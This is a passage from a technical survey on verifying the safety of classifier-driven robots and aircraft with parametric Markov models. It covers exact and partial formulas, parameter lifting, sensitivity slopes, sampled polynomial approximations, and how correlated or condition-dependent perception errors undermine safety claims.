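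These results describe the hardest chains, which may not resemble a model of a robot. The question can be answered in polynomial time if the number of parameters is fixed. It is also easy to decide whether the system can fail at all. The analyst gives every report any admissible probability above zero, since the exact values do not change which transitions exist, and checks whether any path leads to a failure state.

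### Maximising and evaluating a long formula

Even when the formula fits in memory, the analyst has to find its highest value in the parameter region. If no parameter appears with a power above one, that value is at a corner of the region. Otherwise it may be anywhere in the region, and the formula may have several peaks.

Suppose ten identical sensors have the same error rate *e*, and a faulty voting program makes the system fail if exactly one or exactly eight of them are wrong. The failure probability is

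$$10e(1-e)^9 + 45e^8(1-e)^2$$

The failure probability peaks at 0.39 when *e* = 0.1 and at 0.30 when *e* = 0.8. An optimiser that starts at *e* = 0.6 and always moves uphill will find the lower peak and return 0.30 as the maximum. If the limit is 0.35, the analyst will wrongly conclude that the failure probability never exceeds it.

Starting from more points makes such an error less likely but does not rule it out. For a proof, a solver can divide the region into smaller boxes and compute an upper bound for each. With 90 rates, halving every side once produces 2^90 boxes, which is far too many. The solver also has to evaluate the formula, which may be very long, for every box.

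Long formulas can be inaccurate as well as slow. As in the file-transfer example, rounding errors in the multiplied-out form can exceed a very small failure probability, so the computed value can be negative.

Loops add another source of error because the tool divides by 1 minus the probability of staying in the loop. If that probability differs from 1 by only 10⁻¹⁵, standard floating-point arithmetic keeps about one correct digit of the difference. Exact fractions avoid both problems but become long. If error rates have three decimal places, a term of degree 100 can have a 301-digit denominator.

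### When the model leaves choices open

A modeller cannot always give a probability for every event, such as which of two aisles the robot's route planner will choose or whether a pedestrian will wait. A model that leaves such choices open is a Markov decision process. Fixing all the choices turns it into an ordinary Markov chain. For a safety claim, the analyst usually assumes the choices that make failure most likely.

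Suppose that an obstacle stands in the first aisle with probability 0.2, and that the robot hits it if the classifier misses it. The second aisle never has obstacles, but it is narrow, and a false alarm there leads to an impact from behind with probability 0.05. With miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *a*, the worst-case failure probability is

$$\max(0.2\,m,\; 0.05\,a)$$

With 5 percent misses and 10 percent false alarms, the first aisle is worse, with a failure probability of 1 percent against 0.5 percent for the second. If a new classifier lowers the miss rate to 1 percent, the second aisle becomes worse, at 0.5 percent against 0.2 percent. The two pieces of the function meet where *a* = 4*m*. The worst case depends only on the miss rate when *a* is below 4*m*, and only on the false-alarm rate when *a* is above it. A sensitivity analysis at a single point would therefore leave out one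 of the two error rates.

The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of choices. Winkler and colleagues construct models with *n* + 2 states that need at least 2ⁿ combinations of choices to cover all parameter values. Such a model with 22 states needs more than a million combinations, each with its own formula.

To check a safety claim, the analyst does not have to find where the pieces meet. The claim holds if every combination of choices stays within the limit throughout the region. Instead of checking the combinations separately, the analyst can turn each choice between two options into a new parameter, the probability *c* of taking the first option. For the two aisles, this gives

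$$0.2\,m\,c + 0.05\,a\,(1-c)$$

The highest value is always at *c* = 0 or *c* = 1, so the new parameter does not change the worst case. Winkler and colleagues prove that this works for any such model and makes the model only moderately larger. But 20 open choices add 20 parameters to the formula, which may be more than the classifier's error rates do.

If the operator controls the choices, it may be enough that for every classifier in the region, some controller keeps the risk within the limit. In the example, no single choice is best for both classifiers, because the robot should take the second aisle with the first classifier and the first aisle with the new one. Deciding whether there are error rates for which every controller violates the limit is ETR-complete, even when a violation means strictly exceeding the limit.

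### Measured limits

The 2017 tests by Hutschenreiter and colleagues show which models the solvers could compute exactly on one machine within the 30-minute limit. Each solver had 30 gigabytes of memory and one thread of a 2.7-gigahertz processor. The table shows the fastest solver's time for each model. The last column gives a classifier model with a similar number of parameters, although the tested models do not describe classifiers.

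| Model | Equations | Parameters | Fastest time | Comparable classifier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every state linked to every other | 4 | 20 | 0.06 s | Five classes, all error rates separate |
| Every state linked to every other | 5 | 30 | 2.1 s | Six classes |
| Every state linked to every other | 6 | 42 | 221 s | Seven classes |
| Every state linked to every other | 7 | 56 | Over 30 min | Eight classes |
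| Israeli–Jalfon protocol | 15 | 4 | 0.16 s | Misses and false alarms, by day and by night |
| Israeli–Jalfon protocol | 16 | 5 | 9.4 s | The same, with one more error rate |
| Crowds, without merging | 25,103 | 2 | 140 s | One miss rate and one false-alarm rate, many positions |

The two Israeli–Jalfon models have almost the same number of equations, but the one with the extra parameter took almost 60 times as long. Crowds has over a thousand times as many equations and was still solvable because it has only two parameters. Some two-parameter models are harder, such as the Zeroconf model that Spel and colleagues could not solve within their four-hour limit.

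Newer computers and software will be faster, but they may not be able to handle much larger fully linked chains. Going from five states to six multiplied the fastest time by about 100. If that growth continued, a computer 100 times as fast would handle only one more state, or about one more class, in the same time.

A ten-class confusion matrix has 90 free error rates, and every solver already failed at 56. However, those failures were on fully linked chains, which are an extreme case. If a robot makes only one decision and each report leads directly to safety or failure, the failure probability is a weighted sum of error rates, so even 90 rates cause no difficulty. The formula becomes too large when the robot makes many decisions and each one can depend on all the rates.

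Before deriving a formula, the modeller should therefore group the reports that always trigger the same action. If the robot has only three actions, two parameters per class are enough, which reduces the total from 90 to 20. At degree 10, this lowers the maximum number of terms from 17 trillion to 30 million without changing the failure probability. A formula with 30 million terms may still be too long to use, but the actual number of terms may be much lower.

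## Methods for models too large for a formula

An analyst who cannot derive the failure-probability function all at once can often still answer the question they needed it for. Some tools derive the function in parts. Others instead compute a bound for a whole parameter region, the slopes at one point, or an approximation that is accurate over most of a region. These four methods are listed from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

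### Exact formulas in parts

Many chains contain the same small structure again and again. Calinescu and colleagues exploit this in a method called ePMC. An expert first collects the structures that recur in some domain and derives a formula for each. One example is a program that calls several services in turn until one of them succeeds. If service *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, the probability that any of them succeeds is

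$$s = p_1 + (1-p_1)\,p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\,p_3 + \dots$$

When a chain contains this pattern, the tool treats the whole pattern as one step that succeeds with probability *s*. It derives a short formula in *s* for the system and takes the formula for *s* from the library. The answer is a set of formulas, which the user evaluates one after the other.

The taxiing aircraft's run-time guard has the same structure. It takes up to ten images, stopping when it accepts one. If it accepts each image with probability *p*, the probability that it accepts one within ten tries is *s* = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Over three decisions, a formula in *s* has degree 3, but it would have degree 30 if multiplied out in terms of *p*.

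ePMC can only cut out a part of the chain, which Calinescu and colleagues call a fragment, if the part has a single entry state and the chain leaves it only through designated output states. The robot with two routes of 20 checkpoints fits this description. Each route is a fragment, its formula is a product of 20 sums, and the system formula is the average of two symbols. The tool never has to multiply out the two million terms.

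Calinescu and colleagues report that ePMC is several orders of magnitude faster than PARAM, PRISM and Storm, and that it produces much smaller expressions. They tested it on service-based systems and multi-tier software architectures, the two domains for which they had built libraries. Perception systems would need a new library. Solving fragments separately also helps little when the loops that lengthen the formula run between fragments, as they do when every steering error changes the aircraft's position for all later decisions. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) also cites fPMC, a 2023 method by Fang, Calinescu and colleagues that likewise solves fragments first.

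Gainer and colleagues analyze the chain as a whole but change how the tool stores the formula. Their tool stores one large network of additions, multiplications, negations and reciprocals, and each transition probability is a pointer to a node in it. Adding or multiplying two expressions creates one new node, however long the expressions are, and the tool never searches for common factors.

Expressions can also share nodes. At the fork between two aisles, the robot fails if the first classifier is right and the second wrong, or the reverse. Both cases have probability *e*(1 − *e*), so the tool stores that product once and refers to it twice. The tool can also find equal expressions that are written differently by evaluating them at random points and merging them if the results agree. This has a small chance of merging two different expressions, but the tool can bound that chance.

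In four case studies, Gainer and colleagues often got their results 20 to 120 times faster than with ordinary fractions. The networks can grow to millions of nodes, so nobody can read them as formulas. But evaluating one takes a predictable time, proportional to the number of nodes, which suits a machine that has to update its failure probability while it is running. (The model checker that they extended is also called ePMC, but it has nothing to do with the pattern method.)

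They also suggest evaluating the network with intervals instead of single numbers, to track rounding errors. In their tests the intervals were at most about 10⁻¹³ wide. The same method works badly for a whole parameter region. For the fork, the failure probability is 2*e*(1 − *e*). If *e* lies between 0.3 and 0.8, then 1 − *e* lies between 0.2 and 0.7, and interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.12, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

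### Bounding the failure probability over a region

Parameter lifting gives a better bound and needs no formula. Like an interval Markov chain, it lets each state have its own parameter value, although all states actually share one. In the fork's chain, every transition that involves *e* has probability *e* or 1 − *e*, so the worst value in each state is at one end of the range. With only two options per state, an ordinary model checker can find the worst combination. For *e* between 0.3 and 0.8, that combination sets *e* to 0.8 after a correct first report and to 0.3 everywhere else. It gives a bound of 0.77, the same as for the interval chain, while the true maximum is 0.5.

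To tighten the bound, the tool splits the region and treats each piece separately. With a split at 0.55, the first piece runs from 0.3 to 0.55. Its worst choices are 0.55 after a correct report, 0.3 after a wrong one and 0.55 at the start, and they give 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.7 = 0.6325. The second piece gives 0.6075, so the bound for the whole region falls to 0.6325. Further halving brings it closer to the truth:

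| Equal pieces | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.770 |
| 2 | 0.633 |
| 4 | 0.564 |
| 8 | 0.532 |

Suppose the claim is that *F* is at most 0.6. The bounds for the whole region and both halves are above 0.6, so they are inconclusive. The bounds for all four quarters are below 0.6, which proves the claim after seven checks. If a claim is false, splitting alone may take a long time to show it, so the tool also tries single values of *e*. For a limit of 0.45, trying *e* = 0.5 is enough to disprove the claim. Splitting never ends when the limit equals the true maximum. The claim that *F* is at most 0.5 is true, but every piece that contains *e* = 0.5, however small, has a bound above 0.5.

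The delivery robot needs no splitting because each of its error rates appears in only one state. Splitting becomes a problem when rates appear in many states, and a bigger one when there are many such rates, because each adds another range to split. Heck and colleagues nevertheless call parameter lifting the only viable way at present to verify a region for anything beyond toy examples.

### Generalised parameter lifting

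Heck and colleagues replace the list of options in each state with an interval Markov chain. This removes several restrictions that matter for classifiers.

The original method requires every combination of values in the region to be valid, which rules out a box whose upper bounds for one true class add up to more than 1. The generalised method accepts such a box and skips the invalid combinations.

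The original method also excludes any value that removes a transition, such as an error rate of exactly 0, so it cannot handle the confidence interval from a test without errors, which starts at 0. The generalised method accepts such ranges. It finds groups of states in which the chain could circle forever and merges each group into one state, with an extra exit for the case in which the chain never leaves. The failure probability can jump at the endpoint of a range. In one of the paper's examples, the probability of reaching the target is *p* for every *p* below 1 and drops to 0 at *p* = 1. The bounds for a range that includes 1 can therefore differ sharply from those for a range that stops just short of it.

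A parameter can now also be a switch set to either 0 or 1. An engineer could use one to represent whether a guard is installed, then check the versions with and without it in one run. Heck and colleagues tested this on a power-management model with 16 switches and two uncertain probabilities. Their method proved the claim for all 65,536 versions in 0.62 seconds, while checking them one by one took 699 seconds.

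Their second contribution tightens the bounds. Before computing any bound, a procedure they call the big-step transformation merges consecutive transitions that depend on the same parameter. At the fork, it replaces the two reports with a direct transition from the start to the failure state, with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). A numerical routine finds that this expression lies between 0.32 and 0.5 when *e* lies between 0.3 and 0.8. The upper bound on the failure probability is then 0.5, which is exact, and the region needs no splitting. Lifting in its original form could not have used the merged transition, because it only accepts probabilities that rise or fall steadily with the parameter.

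Merging everything would reproduce the full-length formula, so the transformation merges only loop-free parts that depend on a single parameter. It never changes the order in which different parameters occur along a path, because a new order can loosen the bound.

The gains are large but uneven. On the nrp benchmark, the method with the transformation needed one region and two seconds for a model with 100 parameters. Without the transformation, it reached the 60-minute time limit on the version with five parameters. On a circuit model with two parameters, the transformation made some runs much faster but slowed others, where merging long sequences took more time than it saved. It never increased the number of regions. Without the transformation, the generalised method, which has a wider scope than the original, took 1.46 times as long on average.

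One test resembles a classifier with many classes, in which each report leads to a different state. The original method took 126 seconds with 23 possible next states and ran out of its 32 gigabytes of memory with 24, because it lists every combination of extreme values. The generalised method took less than a second with up to 32 next states.

These figures do not show how often the method fails, because Heck and colleagues limited the main comparison to models that at least one version of their method could solve within an hour. The claims to be proved were hard, though. The team searched for the most extreme value in the region by following the gradient, then had the tool try to prove that no point goes beyond that value by more than a small tolerance, as little as 10⁻⁵. These runs used a numerical precision of 10⁻⁶, which an analyst with a limit of one failure in a million would have to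 tighten.

The proof rules in *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* may make it unnecessary to build the combined chain for a system made of several components. In the paper's example, a sender broadcasts a message over a channel to a receiver, and all three are unreliable. One proof shows that the sender has a collision with probability below 0.1 throughout the region. A second shows that if this bound holds, the channel carries the message with probability at least 0.8, and a third shows that the receiver then gets it with probability at least 0.7. Together, the proofs establish the 0.7 bound for the whole system. The difficulty is finding intermediate bounds that are loose enough to prove but tight enough to be useful.

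### Slopes at one point

Slopes are much cheaper than bounds, because a computer can find them with ordinary numbers in place of symbols. The failure probabilities **x** of the non-absorbing states satisfy **x** = *A***x** + **c**, where *A* contains the transition probabilities among those states and **c** the probabilities of failing in the next move. Write ∂ for the slope with respect to one error rate. The product rule gives

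$$\partial\mathbf{x} = (\partial A)\,\mathbf{x} + A\,\partial\mathbf{x} + \partial\mathbf{c}$$

and collecting the terms in ∂**x** on the left gives

$$\partial\mathbf{x} = (I-A)^{-1}\bigl((\partial A)\,\mathbf{x} + \partial\mathbf{c}\bigr)$$

The tool first solves the chain at the estimated rates to get **x**. It then solves a second system with the same matrix, *I* − *A*, and a different right-hand side.

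For the delivery robot's miss rate, only the state *obstacle* contributes to that right-hand side. Raising the miss rate by one percentage point moves one percentage point of probability from *drive*, where the robot fails with probability 0.00265, to certain failure. The entry for *obstacle* is therefore 1 − 0.00265 = 0.99735. The inverse matrix contains the expected number of visits to each state, and the robot visits *obstacle* 0.106 times per delivery on average. Multiplying this number of visits by 0.99735 gives a slope of 0.106, which matches the value from the formula.

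The expected visits do not depend on which error rate the analyst is asking about, so in an ordinary parametric chain, one extra calculation of them can be reused for every slope.

*Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* extends the calculation to chains whose probabilities are known only as intervals. It reports experiments on models with more than a million states and thousands of parameters. When the analyst wants only the few largest slopes, a linear program can find them without computing the rest. In practice, this was orders of magnitude faster than computing every slope separately.

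With intervals, the parameters can be the sample sizes, and the slope then shows how much one more test would lower the upper bound. In the paper's example, a vehicle travels through an area with five kinds of terrain and has an unknown probability of slipping on each. The expected travel time is most sensitive to the slip probability on the fourth terrain, with a slope of 23 steps, compared with 16 for the first. But there are already 60 samples from the fourth terrain and only 12 from the first, so one more sample from the first would lower the upper bound on the travel time by about 2.7 steps, compared with only 0.07 for the fourth. The third terrain has a slope of zero because the route never crosses it.

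With intervals, the slope does not exist everywhere, because the function has a kink where the worst case switches from one choice to another, as with the robot that could take either of two aisles. The paper gives conditions under which the slope exists.

### Slopes from simulated runs

Solving the equations requires the whole matrix in memory. Gall and colleagues avoid this by simulating runs one at a time. The probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities, *p*₁*p*₂⋯*p*ₙ, and the slope of such a product is the product itself times a sum:

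$$\partial(p_1p_2\cdots p_n) = p_1p_2\cdots p_n\left(\frac{\partial p_1}{p_1}+\frac{\partial p_2}{p_2}+\dots+\frac{\partial p_n}{p_n}\right)$$

The program therefore simulates a run, adds up the fractions in the brackets as it goes, and keeps the sum if the run ends in failure. A run that ends safely counts as zero. The average over many runs estimates the slope, with no systematic error if every run eventually ends and some regularity conditions hold.

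For the delivery robot with a miss rate of 2 percent, each missed obstacle adds 1/0.02 = 50 to the sum, and each detected one subtracts about 1. Roughly one run in 470 ends with a missed obstacle and scores about 50, so the average is about 0.106.

The estimate is less reliable when failures are rare. Out of 100,000 simulated deliveries, only about 210 would end with a missed obstacle, which leaves a standard error of about 7 percent of the slope. If failures had a probability of one in a million, 100,000 runs would most likely contain none, and the estimated slope would be zero. The method also can't estimate the slope for an error whose rate is set to zero, because the simulation never takes that transition. In the taxiing model, it would miss the slope of 0.076 for the untested misreading of left headings as right.

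Gall and colleagues tested the sampling method on randomly generated chains. With 100,000 runs per estimate, the error was about 5 percent of the length of the gradient, the vector of all the slopes. The method's computing time depends on how long a run takes and hardly at all on the number of states. At about 260,000 states, a direct exact solver needed more than 200 seconds, and the sampling method was far faster. With a million runs, the sampling method's error in these scaling tests was about 1.3 percent. None of the chains describes a safety system, and the paper does not test rare failures separately.

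They also used the slopes to tune parameters, on 100 chains with 5,000 states and 100 parameters each. Within a limit of 100 seconds, the exact solvers completed only a few steps. Rough estimates from 10 or 100 runs took so little time that the search could complete hundreds of steps, and searches using them improved fastest at first. Using more runs per step eventually brought the search closer to the best value.

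An analyst can also use the same search to look for the error rates that make failure most likely. If it finds a violation, an ordinary check at that point confirms it and refutes the claim. If it finds none, the claim remains unproven, because the search may have stopped at a local maximum below the highest one. In their experiments, Heck and colleagues use a gradient-based search to look for the worst value and parameter lifting to prove the claim.

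### Fitting a polynomial to sampled values

A slope describes one point, and sometimes an analyst wants a picture of the whole region. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, replace the failure-probability function with a short polynomial. Their tool, PacPMA, works as follows:

1. The user chooses the degree of the polynomial, a fraction ε of the region that may be exempt from the guarantee, and an allowed chance η that the guarantee is wrong.
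2. The tool draws random points from the region and runs an ordinary check at each.
3. A linear program finds the coefficients that make the largest error at these points as small as possible. That largest error is the margin λ.

If there are enough points, then with confidence 1 − η the polynomial is within λ of the true function everywhere except on a fraction ε of the region. The abbreviation PAC, for "probably approximately correct", refers to this kind of guarantee. With *m* unknowns, which are the coefficients and the margin, it is enough to draw

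$$\ell \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\eta}+m\right)$$

points. The number of states does not appear in this formula, and neither does the length of the true function. For ε = η = 0.05, the numbers of points are:

| Parameters | Linear polynomial | Quadratic polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 280 | 400 |
| 6 | 440 | 1,280 |
| 26 | 1,240 | 15,280 |
| 90 | 3,800 | 167,600 |

The third row corresponds to the complete confusion matrices of the taxiing aircraft. PRISM would take less than half an hour to run 15,280 checks at its speed for 29 movements.

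The method also works for models that leave choices open. It computes the worst case at each sampled point and fits a single polynomial to these values, without identifying where the worst choice changes. It can also use a simulator in place of a model.

### The exempt fraction

The example in the paper shows what the guarantee leaves out. A cloud service admits a request with probability *p* and repairs a fault locally with probability *q*, or else moves the request to another machine. With *p* between 0.2 and 0.9 and *q* between 0.2 and 0.8, the linear approximation to the highest probability of recovery is

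$$-0.323 + 0.912\,p + 0.352\,q$$

with a margin of 0.082 for ε = η = 0.05. At *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.4, it gives 0.456, while the true value is 0.397, so the error is within the margin. At the corner where both are 0.2, it gives −0.07, an impossible probability. The true value there is 0.04, and the error of 0.11 exceeds the margin. Points outside the margin make up roughly 2 percent of this region, which the guarantee allows.

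Inaccuracy in the exempt fraction can undermine a safety claim, because failure probabilities are often highest in a small corner of the region where all the error rates are high. For example, the delivery robot's region covers 1 to 3.5 percent misses and 3 to 8 percent false alarms. An exempt fraction of 5 percent could be the entire corner with misses above 2.94 percent and false alarms above 6.88 percent, which contains the worst point.

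More parameters make this worse. With six error rates, 5 percent of the region could consist of every classifier whose rates all lie in the upper 61 percent of their ranges. Lowering ε to 0.1 percent only reduces this to the upper 32 percent, and a quadratic fit would then need about 64,000 points.

Chi and colleagues describe the guarantee as statistical rather than pointwise. It holds for the distribution from which the tool draws its points, which is normally uniform over the region and does not describe how likely each classifier is.

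The margin matters as much as the exempt fraction. A margin of 0.082 is too large to support a claim that the failure probability is below 0.005, whatever value the polynomial gives. A higher-degree polynomial usually has a smaller margin but needs more points.

To find the highest value in a region, Chi and colleagues add a search method called DIRECT, which repeatedly divides the region into smaller boxes and concentrates on the promising ones. In tests on 2,997 benchmarks, it solved fewer than their earlier optimiser, but where both succeeded, it was usually faster and often found slightly better values. They also prove a limit on how far the result can be from the true optimum, assuming a known limit on how steeply the function changes. When the search runs on the polynomial, the proof also assumes that the relevant points lie outside the exempt part, which a safety analyst cannot take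 for granted.

### How many random tests find a violation

Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, use the same kind of fit to look for violations. They add the margin on the unfavourable side, so that the polynomial marks every point that might break a requirement, apart from a small exempt fraction. They then calculate how many random points a tester has to try. The arithmetic is the same as for a classifier test that finds no errors. If 1 percent of the region breaks a requirement, 300 independent tests leave a 5 percent chance of finding no violation. With several requirements, the chances of missing each violated requirement add up to the expected number left undiscovered, even if one point can break several at once.

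The calculation also shows that random tests can miss very small dangerous parts of the region. If only one classifier in 100,000 in the region breaks the claim, 300 random tests will almost certainly all pass. They note that searching the marked areas and confirming the suspicious points with a model checker is more direct when the goal is just to find one violation.

At the sample sizes the formula prescribes, the plain linear program can follow the sampled points too closely and produce polynomials with huge coefficients that predict new points badly. The PacPMA experiments therefore use a penalty on large coefficients. The penalised fit doesn't carry the original guarantee, so it is checked afterwards against new, exactly computed points. Anyone who uses PacPMA for a safety claim would benefit from running the same check.

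### Choosing a method

A practical approach is to search for a violation first, since a single violation rules out a proof, and to attempt a proof only if the search finds none. The slopes also show which rates have almost no effect across the region. In the proof, these rates can share a parameter or stay fixed at a safe value, which leaves fewer ranges to split.

| Question | Method | Number of parameters | Guarantee | Typical failure, and how it shows |
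|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the failure probability for any rates? | Formula in parts or with shared expressions | Many, if the chain splits into separate parts | Exact for the model | Parts depend on each other too much; memory runs out |
| Does the claim hold everywhere in the region? | Parameter lifting with splitting | 100 in favourable models, fewer than five in others | Proof for every point | Limit is too close to the true maximum; the number of pieces keeps growing |
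| Which rate matters most near the estimate? | Slopes from linear equations | Thousands | Exact at one point | Slopes change elsewhere; nothing in the output shows it, so repeat at other points |
| The same, for a chain too large to store | Slopes from simulated runs | 100 in tests | Estimate with random error | Failures are too rare; results vary between repetitions or are exactly zero |
| What does the function look like over most of the region? | Polynomial fit | Dozens, depending on the degree | Stated margin, except on a fraction of the region | Poor fit; the margin exceeds the distance to the limit, or fresh points fall outside it |

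## When the formula is right and the assurance is wrong

A sensitivity analysis covers only the symbols in the formula. It gives no information about numbers the modeller fixed or effects the model leaves out.

Suppose a robot looks at a spot three times before driving through it, and collides only if the classifier misses the obstacle every time. If the looks are independent and the miss rate is *m*, the failure probability is *m*³, which is 0.001 when *m* = 0.1. The slope at that point is 0.03, and the failure probability would stay below a limit of 0.005 until *m* reached 0.17. The claim therefore appears robust, but it assumes that the looks are independent, and the formula has no parameter for that assumption.

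### Errors that repeat

Two images taken half a second apart show almost the same scene, so a classifier that misses an obstacle in one will often miss it in the other. Suppose each look repeats the previous result with probability 0.5 and is otherwise independent of it. After a miss, the next look misses with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The probability of missing all three is 0.1 × 0.55², or about 0.030. This is thirty times the value under independence and six times the limit.

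A confusion matrix cannot reveal the problem. Each look still misses 10 percent of obstacles, however often results repeat. To include repetition, the modeller adds the previous result to the state and makes the repetition probability a parameter, ρ. The formula becomes

$$F(m,\rho) = m\,\bigl(\rho + (1-\rho)\,m\bigr)^2$$

With *m* = 0.1, the claim holds for ρ up to about 0.137. Repetition also makes the failure probability more sensitive to the miss rate. At ρ = 0.5, its slope with respect to *m* is 0.36, twelve times the value under independence.

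Estimating ρ requires images in their original order. The analyst takes all misses in the sequences and computes the share *s* that come just before another miss. Since *s* = ρ + (1 − ρ)*m*, the estimate is

$$\rho = \frac{s-m}{1-m}$$

If 110 of 200 misses come just before another miss, *s* is 0.55 and ρ is 0.5. The 200 misses may come from only 15 obstacles, so the analyst should compute the confidence interval by resampling whole sequences rather than single images. The images also have to be as far apart in time as the robot's. In this model, if ρ is 0.95 between neighbouring images taken at 30 per second, it falls to 0.95¹⁵, or 0.46, for a robot that takes two images per second.

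A model that remembers only the previous look may remember too little. Suppose the classifier always misses 5 percent of obstacles, perhaps because of their colour, and misses each of the others with a probability of 5.3 percent, independently on each look. The overall miss rate is again 10 percent. The formula for ρ gives 0.47, and the resulting failure probability is 2.8 percent, but the true value is 5.0 percent. This error can be detected in the data, because the classifier misses 95 percent of obstacles that it has already missed twice, while the model predicts 53 percent. Making "always missed" a separate class of obstacle in the chain corrects the error.

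The right model depends on the cause of the errors. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception in automated driving, compares two reasons a system might misjudge the position of an oncoming car. Errors caused by rain can be independent of one another as long as it rains, but errors caused by the car's reflective surface persist for as long as that car is in view.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the effect of repeated misses in a driving simulator. They replaced the perception system of Apollo, an open-source driving program, with a two-state Markov chain that switches between detecting and missing the vehicle ahead. They varied the detection rate and how long the chain stayed in each state. Raising the detection rate helped prevent collisions only up to about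 75 percent. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

Short gaps can still be harmful. In another test, the system repeatedly lost track of a pedestrian crossing the road. Each time, it could treat the pedestrian as a new obstacle, which made their speed hard to estimate. When the probability of losing track approached one half in each image, the car did not predict the pedestrian's path and failed to brake.

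Repeated reports can make a machine safer. The car that has to stop for a pedestrian from speed 10 does so with probability 0.09 if its reports are independent. If each report repeats the previous one with probability 0.5, the probability of stopping rises to 0.26, because the harmful reports are concentrated in fewer approaches. An analyst therefore cannot assume that independence gives the more optimistic result, and has to compute the result with ρ in the model.

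The same issue arises when a system uses several sensors at once. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) replaces independence with a weaker assumption, that any two of three subsystems fail together at most *k* times as often as they would if they were independent. If each fails with probability *p*, the probability that at least two fail together is at most 3*kp*². The factor *k* could be another parameter, but estimating it takes a lot of data, because joint failures are rare when *p* is small.

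### Conditions that change the error rates

Light and weather can change the error rates for many looks in a row. Suppose the robot with three looks has a miss rate of 5 percent in daylight and 30 percent in the dark, and 20 percent of its crossings take place in the dark. Its average miss rate is 10 percent, but its failure probability is

$$0.8\times 0.05^3 + 0.2\times 0.3^3 = 0.0055$$

This is more than five times the value for a constant rate of 10 percent, even though the looks are independent within each condition.

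For the delivery robot, where a single miss causes a collision, averaging the rates gives nearly the right failure probability over all trips, but the failure probability can still be too high on some of them. An average miss rate of 2 percent could come from 1 percent by day and 6 percent at night, if a fifth of the deliveries are at night. The failure probability would then be 0.16 percent by day and 0.69 percent at night, so the claim of at most 0.5 percent would hold for all deliveries together but fail for a robot that works only at night.

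In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues deal with this problem by giving each condition its own confusion matrix. They divided Boeing's images for the taxiing aircraft into bright and dark. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91 percent of the bright images and 54 percent of the dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and straight, the network reported "centred, heading left" in 44 bright images and the correct answer in 964. In dark images, it gave that wrong answer 621 times and the correct one 499 times. The misreading of straight headings as left, which has a rate of 30 percent in the pooled table, therefore occurs largely in dark images.

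They then computed the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far during 40 decisions. They assumed that it starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9, and took the worst case for the rest:

| First 20 decisions | Next 20 decisions | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
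| Pooled | Pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model samples the lighting condition again at every decision. The failure probability it gives is therefore ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light and far too low for one that taxis only in the dark.

To combine the conditions, Watson and colleagues first summarise each block of 20 decisions, which they call a scenario. For every starting state, the summary gives the probability of failure and the probabilities of ending in each of the other states. In their small example, a scenario that starts in state 1 fails with probability 0.2, ends in state 1 with 0.6 and ends in state 2 with 0.2. From state 2, it fails with probability 0.1. Two scenarios in a row, starting in state 1, therefore fail with probability

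$$0.2 + 0.6\times 0.2 + 0.2\times 0.1 = 0.34$$

Computing the summaries for the aircraft took 80 seconds, and combining them into any sequence added very little time. PRISM's parametric method took 7 seconds for one bright scenario but ran out of its default one gigabyte of memory for two.

The order of the conditions is often unknown in advance, but the failure probability can still be bounded by finding a limit on the starting risk that every scenario preserves. If the aircraft starts a scenario with a failure risk of at most ε under every condition, and the runs without a failure meet the same requirement at the end, then *k* scenarios in any order fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With bright and dark scenarios mixed freely, this has been proved for ε = 0.306. The resulting bounds, 52 percent for two scenarios and 84 percent for five, are valid but of little use for a safety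 claim. With bright scenarios alone, it has been proved for ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 9.6 percent for ten scenarios.

They also analysed a simulated F1Tenth car, a small racing car that measures distances with a laser scanner. The conditions are straight segments, left turns and right turns. From a good starting position, the car fails with probability at most 6.9 percent on four right turns and 33.8 percent on four left turns, and it never fails on four straights. A designer might therefore allow it only on clockwise tracks. ε has to be 0.74 if the track can contain all three kinds of segment in any order, but it can be 0.13 if there are no left turns.

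Watson and colleagues warn that readers should take the high error probabilities "with a grain of salt", because the models are highly abstract. The racing car's controller, for example, always has correct information about which kind of segment it is on. An analyst must also list the conditions and collect data for each. The analyst can find missing conditions by sorting the test images by time of day, weather or location, provided someone recorded those details, and checking whether the error rates differ by more than chance would explain.

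### States that mix easy and hard inputs

Even under one condition, a state may be too coarse. Suppose a state covers distances from 10 to 20 metres, and the classifier misses 5 percent of obstacles in the nearer half and 25 percent in the farther half. If the test images cover both halves equally, the miss rate for the state is 15 percent. A fast car may take its only image in that state near 20 metres, where the rate is 25 percent. Changing the controller can therefore change the effective error rate even if the classifier stays the same.

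Watson and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the discrete state and the condition fully determine the probabilities of the reports. An analyst can test that assumption by splitting the images from one state into smaller groups and comparing their error rates. If the rates differ, the analyst can split the state or widen its interval, as Cleaveland and colleagues did for braking cars.

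A third option is to fit a smooth curve of detection probability against distance and use the curve's confidence interval. Cleaveland and colleagues tried this and found that the interval did not contain the true detection probabilities as often as it should. The interval describes uncertainty about the curve's parameters, but a real detector may not follow a curve of that shape. The method worked almost perfectly in their synthetic test, but there the true detection probabilities followed exactly the kind of curve they fitted.

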